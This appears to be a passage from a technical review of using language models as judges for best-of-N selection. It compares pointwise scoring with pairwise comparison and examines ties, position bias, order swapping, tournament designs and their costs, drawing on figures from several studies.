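Landesberg averaged five scores per candidate on 500 prompts. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, or by about 15 prompts. Breaking ties at random would not change the expected accuracy, so the three-point gain measures how much useful information averaging added, which was little given how many ties disappeared. These accuracy figures come from a separate pilot and are not comparable with the 31.6% top-1 accuracy in the main experiment.

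Full repetition takes 20 calls per prompt for four candidates. Landesberg used the same data to simulate a cheaper version:

1. Score each candidate once.
2. If the leader is at least 0.10 ahead on a scale from 0 to 1, stop.
3. Otherwise, rescore only the top two until the gap reaches 0.10 or each has three scores.

This version reached 51.0% with an average of 7.7 calls, which is 87% of the improvement for 23% of the extra calls. Its maximum is eight calls, so it rescored the top two candidates for nearly every prompt and saved calls mainly by not rescoring the other two. When three or four candidates tie in the first round, the choice of which two to rescore is arbitrary and may leave out the best answer.

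Repeated scores also help a system decide when to consult a stronger judge. The gap between the top two scores is useless for this if it is almost always zero. The spread of the five scores had a correlation of 0.26 with how much a perfect choice would have gained, compared with 0.01 for the gap.

In the experiment by Kwok and colleagues, increasing the number of evaluations from one to 16 reduced the standard judge's tie rate from 26.7% to 5.5%. It also raised the accuracy of expected scores, which had no ties to break, from 74.7% to 77.5%. The gains slowed as the number of evaluations grew, because on harder pairs the judge tended to make the same mistake each time.

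### Scoring separate criteria

The question "Is this attempt correct?" covers several issues at once, and a judge may base its score on whichever one stands out. Repeating the question does not fix this. Kwok and colleagues split it into three criteria: whether the attempt met all the requirements, whether the final output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. Each criterion alone gave an accuracy between 75.2% and 76.4%. Averaging all three gave 78.3%, slightly more than 16 repetitions had achieved.

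Scoring criteria separately reduces ties, because two answers are less likely to match on every criterion, and improves accuracy, because errors on different criteria partly cancel. But averaging the scores can let an answer that misses an essential requirement beat one that is adequate throughout, since 9, 9 and 4 add up to more than 7, 7 and 7. A developer can give the essential requirement more weight or make it a condition for winning, but has to know in advance which requirements are essential.

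Kwok and colleagues also combined expected scores, eight repetitions and the three criteria with a tournament among the candidates. Using this combination to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench 2 task raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. The ceiling was 92.1%, so the method recovered 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it recovered 25%.

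### Is the scale too coarse?

A natural explanation for the ties is that 20 values are too few. Landesberg tested this with a simulation in which the judge's underlying accuracy stayed the same while the number of score levels changed:

| Score levels | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Continuous | 57.6% |
| 100 | 57.3% |
| 20 | 54.9% |
| 10 | 51.1% |
| 5 | 40.8% |

Scoring on 20 levels instead of a continuous scale reduces recovery by only 2.7 points, though Landesberg calls 20 levels "a meaningful bottleneck". The loss becomes serious at five levels.

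Landesberg also rounded real scores to 20 levels. For 3,741 Chatbot Arena prompts, recovery stayed at 20.7% and the tie rate moved from 65.1% to 65.2%. Recovery was also unchanged on mathematics problems, RewardBench 2 and HelpSteer2. The test is weak, at least for Chatbot Arena, because those scores already took only about 20 values.

A stronger test is whether the judge uses a finer scale when given one. When Wang and colleagues expanded their scale from 9 to 99 points, the tie rate of GPT-4o's most likely scores rose from 17% to 20%, and its accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Llama's tie rate dropped from 35% to 24%, but its accuracy barely changed. When they instead used the expected score, rounded to a whole number, the finer scale cut GPT-4o's tie rate from 16% to 3%.

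Even a yes-or-no scale can be enough if the judge scores each solution many times. Son and colleagues had the GPT-OSS models score each mathematics solution 64 times and averaged the scores. Asking only whether the solution was correct gave nearly the same ranking as asking for a score on a 10-point scale, with rank correlations of about 0.94 and 0.95 for the two models.

The main problem is how the judge uses the scale. Asking for scores out of 1,000 would do little if the judge still gave most candidates the same round number. Recovery is also low because the judge often ranks candidates wrongly even when it gives them different scores. Direct comparison often identified the better of two candidates with tied scores, so some of the missing information is recoverable, but none of the pointwise repairs recovered much of it in Landesberg's data.

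### Where weighted scores kept up with comparisons

Licht and colleagues make the best case for repairing pointwise scores instead of replacing them. They used five open language models to measure three properties of political texts: fear of immigration in survey responses, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. People had compared the texts in pairs, and a statistical model turned those comparisons into a reference position for each text. The language models either scored each text from 1 to 9, with probability weighting, or compared the same pairs.

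Comparisons gave better measurements than plain scores, but weighted scores matched or beat comparisons. These are the rank correlations with the reference positions for Qwen 2.5 72B, with five worked examples in the prompt:

| Property | Weighted pointwise scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Negativity | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.56 |

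The two methods predicted equally well which text in a pair people would choose, with accuracies of 77%, 81% and 67% on the three datasets. Weighting did not always smooth out the scores, though. Llama 3.3 70B put so much probability on its most likely score that its weighted scores for the advertisements still bunched around a few values.

The task differs from best-of-N selection because all the texts in a dataset belong to one pool, and a researcher can meaningfully compare any two of them. A judge can raise its rank correlation over the whole pool by telling a vicious advertisement from a mild one, whereas in best-of-N selection only distinctions among answers to the same prompt help. The social-science results therefore show that weighting can repair scores for measurement, but not that it can replace pairwise comparison for selection.

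Wang and colleagues' results are closer to best-of-N selection because both answers in each pair respond to the same prompt. On RewardBench, GPT-4o reached 90.5% accuracy comparing the two answers directly and 88.0% using expected pointwise scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, expected pointwise scores were more accurate, at 79.3% against 76.8% for its best pairwise method.

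## What changes when the judge sees two answers together

Best-of-N selection only requires a ranking, but a pointwise judge has to score every candidate and apply the same scale consistently across separate calls. Suppose one answer should score 80 and another 76. If the judge scores the first 3 points too low and the second 5 points too high, the scores are 77 and 81, and the worse answer wins. When both answers are in one prompt, the judge is more likely to err in the same direction on both, and the error they have in common cancels out in the comparison.

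*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument, citing the Bradley–Terry model of choice. In that model, the chance that one option beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths, so adding 10 to every strength changes no prediction. The argument shows that comparison can work without a fixed scale, but experiments are needed to measure how inconsistent pointwise scores are in practice.

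Wang and colleagues note that a judge rating two answers in one call writes one score first, so the second score depends on it. After giving answer A an 8, the judge can give answer B a 7 to mark a small difference that two separate calls might have rounded away. This dependence also means that the order of the answers can affect the result. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one small model to score answers alone and another to score them in pairs. The pairwise model used fewer distinct scores but left wider gaps between better and worse answers.

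A pairwise prompt can also push the judge to choose between the answers. Landesberg's prompt requires a choice unless the answers are "truly indistinguishable". A pointwise prompt cannot give this instruction, because the judge does not see the other candidate's score.

### A mistake that shows only by contrast

The competition problem with the popular wrong answer of 576 illustrates what a second answer can add. Its three equations raise x, y or z to the base-2 logarithm of the product of the other two. With X, Y and Z for the logarithms of x, y and z, the first equation becomes

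X × (Y + Z) = constant

and the other two have the same form. Reversing the signs of X, Y and Z leaves the left side of each equation unchanged, so every solution has a mirror image. If one has a product xyz of 576, the other has a product of 1/576. A solver who assumes that all three numbers are greater than 1 finds only the first.

The algebra after that assumption can be sound, so a judge checking the steps may find nothing wrong. This would explain why one such solution received near-perfect ratings when judged alone. Buvanesh and colleagues had it rated again in random groups of four. In one group, three solutions gave the answer 576 and one gave 1/576. The judge first compared the final answers, then noticed that a number with a negative logarithm is still positive. After checking that 1/576 satisfied the equations, it gave the three wrong solutions a 1 and the correct one a 10.

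This only works if the group contains a different answer. Of the other 127 solutions in the pool, 66 had the same wrong answer, so the chance that all three companions in a random group shared it was

(66 × 65 × 64) / (127 × 126 × 125) ≈ 0.14

About 17 in 20 groups should therefore have contained a different answer, and the judge gave the solution a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20. This may be a coincidence, but it is the result to expect if the judge caught the error whenever the answers in a group disagreed. If the judge saw only one other solution, the chance of a different answer would be 48%, so in more than half of pairwise comparisons it would see the same mistake twice.

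Singh and colleagues describe similar cases in code. For one problem, 4 of 16 programs were correct, but a small Qwen3 model gave 12 of the 16 full marks when it scored each one alone. At least eight wrong programs shared the top score, and pointwise scoring selected one that was too slow on large inputs. Pairwise comparison selected a correct program that used a faster method. For another problem, the only correct program scored 8 alone and a wrong one scored 10, but the correct program won all its comparisons. Singh and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, but pairwise selection also beat pointwise selection across their benchmarks, by up to 10 percentage points.

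### The audit of 7,000 pairs

Landesberg tested whether comparison recovers the information that pointwise ties hide. He took 7,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers and checked two sets of preferences against the reference labels, one from separate scores and one from direct comparisons:

| Measure | Pointwise scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Tie rate | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with labels on untied pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
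| Agreement with ties counted as coin tosses | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from pairs with tied scores. The pointwise scores tied on 3,662 pairs whose labels differed. The pairwise judge picked a winner in 97.9% of these cases and was right 78.5% of the time, 28.5 points better than a coin toss. Since about 60% of pairs had tied scores, this accounts for roughly 17 points of the 20-point rise in overall agreement. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% where the labels were close to 94.1% where they were far apart.

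The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy controls, each with one answer from the deliberately unhelpful system. Landesberg warns that they inflate recovery, but they cannot explain the gap between the formats. Suppose pointwise scores ranked the controls almost perfectly and did no worse than chance on the other pairs. The controls could then account for at most about 21% of the total possible gain, because pointwise recovery was only 21.1% overall. Without them, pairwise recovery would still be at least

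(0.612 − 0.211) / (1 − 0.211) ≈ 0.51

Landesberg does not mention swapping or randomising the order of the answers, so a preference for one position could also have moved the pairwise figures in either direction.

Landesberg also chose among four candidates by ranking them on their wins in the available comparisons. Recovery on 3,741 prompts rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, a result he calls exploratory. Almost no prompt had verdicts on all six pairs, and if the verdicts came from the 7,000-pair audit, there were fewer than two per prompt on average. Under the bell-curve model, one perfect verdict on a random pair would give a recovery of about 55% (0.56 / 1.03). Reaching 51.3% with so few imperfect verdicts is surprising, and the pairs may have been more informative than a random sample.

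### The round robin that pointwise scoring won

When Landesberg had the judge compare all six pairs for every prompt, pointwise scoring came out ahead:

| Judge | Prompts | Pointwise recovery | Pairwise recovery | Pointwise tokens | Pairwise tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 199,087 | 478,549 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 180,389 | 370,950 |

Pairwise judging used more than twice as many tokens and chose worse answers. A version with only four of the six comparisons did slightly better than the full set, with recoveries of 14.5% and 73.2%. More verdicts from the same judge should normally help, so chance probably had a large effect on these figures.

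Landesberg gives no confidence intervals for this trial but reports the gain per thousand tokens. Multiplying that by the number of tokens gives GPT-5 a total gain over random choice, across the 40 prompts, of 2.35 for pointwise scoring and 2.02 for pairwise judging. If the labels run from 0 to 1 as elsewhere, a single prompt could produce the difference of 0.33, for example if pairwise judging picked an answer labelled 0.50 where pointwise scoring picked one labelled 0.83. The difference for GPT-4.1-mini is 1.11 over 100 prompts, which three or four such prompts could produce.

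### Why the two audits disagree

For GPT-5, the two audits differ mostly in pointwise scoring. Pairwise recovery was similar in both, at 61.2% and 68.6%, while pointwise recovery was 21.1% in one and 79.8% in the other. The number of candidates cannot explain this gap, because pointwise recovery was also low, at 21.0%, in the main experiment with four candidates.

Luck is also unlikely to explain the difference between 21.0% and 79.8%. The main experiment's 95% confidence interval extended about 2.2 points either side of 21.0%. With 40 prompts instead of 5,000, it would extend roughly 25 points either side, and 79.8% is far outside that range. By the same reasoning, luck could easily explain the 11-point difference between GPT-5's two formats in the round robin.

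The jump would make sense if GPT-4.1-nano produced the pointwise scores in both the main experiment and the 7,000-pair audit, a possibility raised earlier. GPT-5.2, which is closely related to GPT-5, had a pointwise recovery of 69.4% on 500 prompts, so 79.8% looks more plausible for GPT-5 than 21%.

The labels may also have favoured pointwise scoring. Landesberg does not say which labels he used in the round robin, but if they were GPT-5's own pointwise scores, as in the main experiment, GPT-5 was judging pointwise by nearly the same procedure that produced them. GPT-4.1-mini's pointwise recovery ranged from 2.2% to 43.6% across trials with different prompts and labels.

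The prompts differed in their criteria as well as in the number of answers. The pointwise prompt includes accuracy, while the published pairwise prompt lists relevance instead and never mentions accuracy. If the labels reward accuracy, this puts pairwise judging at a disadvantage.

Both results could be right if comparison helps mainly when pointwise scores tie. But the large gain on 7,000 pairs is weak evidence because of the doubt about the models, and the round robin is too small to show that pointwise scoring is generally better.

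### Correct and incorrect programs

Tests on code avoid the problem of disputed labels. *CodeJudgeBench*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), contains 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is not, according to automatic checks. For code generation, the researchers had ten open models score each program alone from 1 to 5. The same models also compared the programs directly, in both orders and without the option of a tie. Half of the ten are shown here:

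| Judge | Correct program scored higher | Scores tied | Pointwise accuracy, ties as coin tosses | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5% | 46.9% | 68.9% | 72.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 46.1% | 46.6% | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 49.2% | 64.1% | 74.9% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 27.1% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.1% | 47.5% | 44.8% | 67.1% |

About half of all pairs tied. Jiang and colleagues give no credit for ties, but even with half credit for each tie, pairwise judging was more accurate for all ten models, by 3 to 22 points. The pointwise figures appear to cover only 1,011 of the 2,103 code-generation pairs. On those pairs, pairwise accuracy for the first four models in the table was within three points of the figures shown.

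Comparison did not always resolve the ties well. If Qwen3-14B's comparisons were right on every pair its scores had ranked correctly, they were right on at most about 60% of the tied pairs. Besides producing ties, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored the wrong program higher more often than the correct one.

Jiang and colleagues point out that correctness is a yes-or-no matter, so a graded scale suits it poorly. Two programs that both look right may both get a 5. However, part of the gain could come from an instruction in the pairwise prompt for the judge to write its own solution first. The researchers do not describe this step for pointwise scoring.

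Even a fairly accurate pairwise judge can fail when there are several wrong programs to reject. A judge that is right 80% of the time has only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of getting four independent comparisons right. In a test with five programs per problem, a judge succeeded only if it preferred the correct program to every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 81.9% of cases with programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but in only 42.5% with its own. All 17 judges in this test did worse on Gemini's programs than on Claude's, so Gemini's errors are probably harder to spot.

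### Training a pointwise judge to avoid ties

A judge that reads one answer at a time can be trained to produce fewer ties. Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama models as judges on 22,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The pointwise judge scored the two answers in separate calls and earned a reward if the better one scored higher. After training, it tied on only 8% to 17% of pairs in two test sets, depending on model size.

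After this training, the choice of format made little difference to accuracy. The researchers report that pointwise judging matched or beat pairwise judging. With the larger model, pointwise accuracy was 65.0% against 61.2% on one test set, and both formats scored 60.0% on the other. But they counted a pairwise verdict as correct only if the judge was right with the answers in both orders, and they counted a pointwise tie as wrong. If ties count as half correct and pairwise accuracy is averaged over the two orders, pairwise judging is slightly ahead, at 72.6% against 71.9% and 70.8% against 68.3%.

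### Mistakes that repetition fixes and mistakes it entrenches

A judge can err at random or make the same mistake every time. Buvanesh and colleagues distinguish these errors using pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution. Let Z be 1 if the incorrect solution scores at least as high as the correct one, and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability that Z is 1, which is also its average.

Because Z is always 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, so the average of Z² is also p. Variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average:

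variance = p − p² = p(1 − p)

Rearranging gives

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The left side is the ranking error for the pair. A perfect judge would have p = 0, so p measures how far the judge's average result is from the ideal, and p² is the squared bias. The second term is the variance. Averaging both terms over all such pairs splits the total ranking error into squared bias and variance.

For a pair with p = 0.3, the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21. For a pair with p = 0.7, the squared bias is 0.49 and the variance is again 0.21. The judge is equally inconsistent on both pairs, but repetition has opposite effects. Suppose the judge ranks each pair several times independently and the majority verdict decides:

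| Judgments per pair | Error if p = 0.3 | Error if p = 0.7 | Average variance | Average squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 16% | 84% | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 15 | 5% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Repeating the judgment nearly eliminates the error on the first pair and makes the error on the second almost certain. The average error stays at 50%, so the judge becomes more consistent but not more accurate. Averaging scores has a similar effect, because it increasingly favours the solution with the higher expected score, whether or not it is correct.

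Showing the judge more than one solution can change p itself. Buvanesh and colleagues had two small open models score solutions to mathematics and programming problems, both one at a time and in random groups of two, four and eight. Scoring one at a time had a higher bias than scoring in groups, but on the programming problems groups of eight had a higher bias than smaller groups. Some of the extra bias in scoring one at a time may come from ties, because the definition of Z counts a tie as an error even though a random choice would be right half the time.

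Joint scoring still leaves consistent mistakes, or bias. With groups of four, going from 10 rounds of scoring to 20 reduced the variance by 19% to 28% but changed the squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, depending on the model and the type of problem. The researchers extended a curve fitted to the falling variance, held bias at its 20-round level, and estimated that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error as computation grows. This extrapolation is for groups of four, so it may not hold for pairs or for pointwise scoring.

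A different judge can correct some mistakes that asking the same judge again cannot. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's own solutions, the ranking error fell from 0.17 to 0.07 in mathematics and from 0.23 to 0.13 in programming. Even a judge with about as much bias can make different mistakes. Gemma-4-E4B had nearly the same squared bias as Qwen on the programming problems, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, and Gemma was right on slightly more than half of those.

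## Position bias and judging each pair in both orders

Pairwise judges also show position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first in the prompt, or whichever comes second, regardless of quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found it in early judges, most of which favoured the first position. Newer judges may favour either position, and the same judge's preference can change from one task to another.

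### How to measure it

The usual test for position bias is to judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) call the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer both times its position consistency. For the remaining pairs, they use a separate score to measure which position the judge favors, from −1 if it always picks the first answer to 1 if it always picks the second.

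The flip rate and the overall lean towards one position both matter. A judge that changes its verdict on 40% of pairs when the order is swapped, favouring the first position in half of them and the second in the other half, has no overall lean but is unreliable on those pairs.

Some flips are random, because a judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. Shi and colleagues checked this by repeating identical prompts three times. On MT-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its most common verdict 96% of the time, but its position consistency was 82%. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), judges saw each pair ten times in each order. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of prompts in each order. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 82% in one order and 76% in the other.

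*mimeo* (2026) points out that chance consistency is not 50% for a judge that can declare a tie. Suppose a judge ignores the answers, declares a tie 80% of the time and picks each position 10% of the time. Its two verdicts will match on 66% of pairs (0.8² + 2 × 0.1²).

### Current rates

Guan and Du measured how often their judges picked the first of two solutions. GPT-5-mini did so only 32% to 36% of the time when it compared solutions by GPT-5.2 on five tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, was closer to even, at 43% to 49%. The direction of the bias also depended on which model wrote the solutions. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5-mini picked the first solution 35% of the time when GPT-5.2 had written both, but 68% of the time when the much weaker Qwen3-8B had.

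These rates imply a minimum number of flips. If a judge sees every pair in both orders and always names a winner, each consistent pair adds one win to each position, so only flipped pairs can move the rate away from 50%. A rate of 32% therefore means that at least 36% of pairs flipped, which is twice the 18-point gap from 50%. Many pairs may still have flipped when the rate is near 50%, because flips that favor the first position cancel flips that favor the second.

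Results on other tasks vary widely:

- On chatbot answers containing advertising, eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026) had an average swap error of 31%, and the best had 24%.
- On research proposals, ten of the eleven judges in *Ideation Arena* (2026) were consistent on 71% to 93% of pairs, while GPT-4o managed 45%.
- On search results, order swapping in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) turned between 24% and 45% of comparisons into ties.
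- Claude Opus 5's consistency in *mimeo* ranged from 54% to 88% across four measurements.

Some recent judges do much better on standard benchmarks. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns probabilities without written reasoning. JEV changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs (5%) when the order was reversed, and GPT-6 Astra was the most stable judge they tested. The studies differ in their tasks and in how they treat ties, so their figures can't be used to rank judges across studies.

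### Close pairs flip most

Shi and colleagues found that judges' verdicts are more consistent across the two orders when the answers differ more in quality. This evidence is partly circular, because they estimated quality from the judges' own verdicts and counted each flipped pair as a tie. Frequent flips therefore automatically make two sets of answers look close in quality.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, avoided this by using human ratings. Their judges compared school reading texts for ease of understanding and student essays for quality. The table shows consistency on the quarter of pairs with the closest human ratings and the quarter with the most different ones, along with the share of all flipped pairs that the first position won:

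| Judge | Texts: close | Texts: far | Texts: flips won by first | Essays: close | Essays: far | Essays: flips won by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 97% | 62% | 84% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 89% | 77% | 94% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 99% | 78% | 95% | 86% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 100% | 19% | 53% | 100% |

Every judge was less consistent on close pairs, and best-of-N selection is likely to produce many of them because the candidates usually come from the same model. When swapping the order changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the judge almost always favoured the first position on reading texts and the second on essays, so a developer cannot measure a judge's position bias on one task and use that measurement to correct for it on another.

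### A quality difference plus an offset

A simple model explains why close pairs suffer most. Let p be the probability that the judge picks answer X over answer Y, and take the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are zero when p is 50%. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a model that dates back to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977:

log-odds with X first = d + b

log-odds with X second = d − b

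Here d is how strongly the judge prefers X for its content, and b is the position offset, which is positive if the judge favours the first position. The offset rarely changes the winner when d is large, but when b is larger than d in magnitude, the more likely verdict depends on the order of the responses.

Averaging the two lines cancels the offset and gives d, and half their difference gives b. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this also works if the judge can declare a tie, because the log-odds compare only the chances of the two possible wins.

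Suppose X is the better answer and wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 55% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.20, so the content effect d is their average, 0.79, and the position offset b is half their difference, 0.59. Without the position offset, the judge would pick X about 69% of the time. Judging in only one order cannot separate the two effects, because log-odds of 1.39 could come entirely from content or entirely from position.

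The offset can differ from pair to pair and still cancel, as long as it is the same size in both orders of a given pair. Cancelling it can also reveal a preference that doesn't show up in the verdicts alone. If d is 0.2 and b is 0.6, X has a 69% chance of winning in the first position and a 40% chance in the second. A judge that returns its most likely verdict would pick X in the first order and the other response in the second, but the average log-odds still favour X.

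Averaging the probabilities instead of the log-odds picks the same winner for a single pair, but it understates the preference when the offset is large. With a preference d of 0.5 and an offset b of 2, the two probabilities are 92% and 18%, which average to 55%, while the preference without the offset is 62%. This matters when a system combines results from several pairs, and Cai and colleagues show that averaged probabilities generally do not fit a single set of candidate strengths.

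### Why a coin flip wastes the second call

Many judges return only a verdict. A common rule is to ask in both orders, accept the verdict if the two agree, and flip a coin if they do not. With the 80% and 55% from the example, and assuming that the two calls err independently, the possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both verdicts right | 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44 |
| Both verdicts wrong | 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09 |
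| Verdicts disagree | 0.47 |

The rule picks the better answer 67.5% of the time (0.44 + 0.47 / 2). A single call in random order is right 80% of the time in one order and 55% in the other, which also averages 67.5%, so the second call does not improve accuracy.

This is true in general. Let F be 1 if the judge picks the better answer when it comes first, and 0 otherwise. Let S be the same for when it comes second. The rule returns the better answer with certainty if F + S is 2, with probability ½ if it is 1, and never if it is 0. In every case the probability is (F + S) / 2, so

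accuracy with both orders = (average of F + average of S) / 2

One call in random order uses F half the time and S half the time, so it gives the same average. The proof does not require the two verdicts to be independent.

Comparing order swapping with a fixed order can therefore be misleading. If a test set always puts the better answer first, swapping lowers the example judge's accuracy from 80% to 67.5%. But the 80% overstates how accurate the judge would be in real use, where the better answer isn't known in advance and so can't always be put first.

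### What the second call can buy

Judging each pair in both orders guarantees that neither answer benefits from its position. Randomizing the order removes the advantage only on average, so an individual answer can still benefit from where it was placed.

A second verdict also reduces variance, provided the system keeps a split verdict as half a point. Here the better answer's score is the average over verdicts, with one point for each verdict in its favour. In the example, a single call in random order has a variance of 0.675 × 0.325, or 0.219. Averaging one call in each order lowers it to 0.102. Averaging two calls that each use a random order would lower it to 0.110, so most of the reduction comes from the second verdict and only a little from balancing the positions. If the system settles a split verdict with a coin flip, the half point becomes a zero or a one and the variance returns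 to 0.219.

The second call is most useful for showing where the two verdicts disagree, because the judge is less reliable on those pairs. In the example, the judge is right on 83% of the pairs where its verdicts agree (0.44 / 0.53), while a coin flip is right on half of the others. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found a similar but smaller difference for four judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with objectively correct labels. The verdict from the original order was right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the order did not change the verdict, and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did.

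If a judge's verdict changes when the answers are swapped, a system can treat the pair as a tie, ask again or call a stronger judge. Asking again may take many calls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare closely matched answers 50 times in random order. On average, it took 11 verdicts for their majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. That majority may still be wrong, because if a judge favors the wrong answer most of the time, more verdicts make that answer more likely to win.

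Li and colleagues averaged JEV's confidence over both orders, accepted its verdict when the average was high, and otherwise asked a stronger judge, GPT-6 Astra. The system sent 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6 Astra and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost. JEV's confidence was 0.9 or higher on only 3 of the 95 pairs where its verdict flipped, so a threshold of 0.9 would have sent the other 92 to GPT-6 Astra.

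With an open model, it may be possible to skip some of the second calls. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, a simple classifier used the judge's internal activations from one order to predict whether the verdict would flip. It did better than a combination of other features, including the verdict itself.

### Rules for combining the verdicts

Guan and Du apply the coin-flip rule separately to each of the five judges that vote on a pair. When every verdict names a winner, this is as likely to be right as calling each judge once in a random order. If the five judges err independently, each with the 80% and 55% accuracies from the example, the majority is right about 80% of the time under either method. If each judge instead abstains when its two verdicts disagree, the vote is right about 88% of the time, because random votes are no longer counted alongside consistent ones. Real judges share many errors,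 so the gain would be smaller.

Flipping a coin when the two orders disagree can do worse than a single call if the judge may answer "no preference". Suppose a judge picks the better answer in one order and has no preference in the other. Guan and Du's rule treats this as a disagreement and picks the better answer half the time. A single call in random order, with a coin flip if the judge has no preference, would pick it three-quarters of the time. Counting "no preference" as half a point for each answer and choosing the answer with more points would pick it every time.

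Summing probabilities keeps more information than counting verdicts because a narrow preference adds less than a strong one. Kwok and colleagues rescale the two expected scores from a pairwise call to run from 0 to 1, then treat their difference as log-odds, which limits the probabilities to between 27% and 73%. Probability is almost linear in log-odds over that range, so a constant offset from position bias nearly cancels when a system adds the probabilities from both orders.

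### Balancing positions around a ring

Kwok and colleagues also balance positions without judging any pair twice. They arrange the candidates in a circle in random order and compare each with the next. For four candidates W, X, Y and Z, the comparisons are W–X, X–Y, Y–Z and Z–W, where the first letter is the answer shown first. Each candidate appears once in each position, and N candidates take N calls instead of the 2N needed to judge the same pairs in both orders.

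Let w, x, y and z be the strengths of candidates W, X, Y and Z. The log-odds in favour of W are w − x + b in its first comparison and w − z − b in its last. Their sum is 2w − x − z, because the offset b cancels.

The ring can also reveal the size of the offset. Adding the log-odds in favour of the first answer all the way round gives

(w − x + b) + (x − y + b) + (y − z + b) + (z − w + b) = 4b

If the four log-odds are 1.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 1.2, they add up to 2.4, so the offset b is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 from each leaves the judge's preferences without the offset. Cai and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons can identify the offset even if each pair appears in only one order, as long as they contain a suitable cycle.

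The ring needs a stronger assumption than order swapping does, namely that the position offset is about the same for different pairs. This assumption can fail, since GPT-5-mini favors one position when judging solutions by GPT-5.2 and the other when judging solutions by Qwen3-8B. However, candidates from one model for one prompt are probably more alike than solutions from two different models.

A candidate's total also depends on its neighbours. With strengths of 1.0, 0.9, 0 and 0.8 around the circle, the best candidate totals 0.3 (2.0 − 0.9 − 0.8), while the second-best totals 0.8 (1.8 − 1.0 − 0). Kwok and colleagues use the ring's results to choose a few leading candidates, compare these with all the others, and return the candidate with the highest average preference probability across the ring and the later comparisons. The later comparisons need balanced positions too, or the offset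 will consistently favour or penalise the leaders.

### Preferences that follow the answer

Order swapping removes only the part of a preference that depends on position. Suppose the judge also likes X's confident tone. If g is the true difference in quality, c is the effect of the tone and b is the effect of position, the log-odds of preferring X are g + c + b with X first and g + c − b with X second. Their average is g + c, so the effect of the tone remains in full. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) combined verdicts from both orders, yet adding an irrelevant feature such as assertiveness to the losing answer still reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences.

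For the same reason, consistency is a poor measure of accuracy. On the reading texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet when Brocai and Becker combined the verdicts from both orders into a ranking for each judge, the two rankings correlated almost equally with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma's few consistent verdicts were enough to separate texts that were far apart in the ranking, though it could not order those in the middle. On JudgeBench, the four judges were wrong on 31% to 40% of the pairs where they chose the same answer in both orders.

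## Turning comparisons into one winner, and what it costs

Methods for turning pairwise verdicts into one winner differ in which pairs they judge and how they combine the results. With 16 candidates and one judgment per item, the main methods cost:

| Method | Judge calls | Calls with order swapping | Stages that must run one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | 16 | does not apply | 1 |
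| Knockout | 15 | 30 | 4 |
| Round robin | 120 | 240 | 1 |
| V1, three comparisons per candidate | 48 | 96 | 6 or more |
| Pivot tournament, three pivots | 58 | 116 | 2 |
| Random groups of four, ten rounds | 40 | reshuffles instead | 1 |

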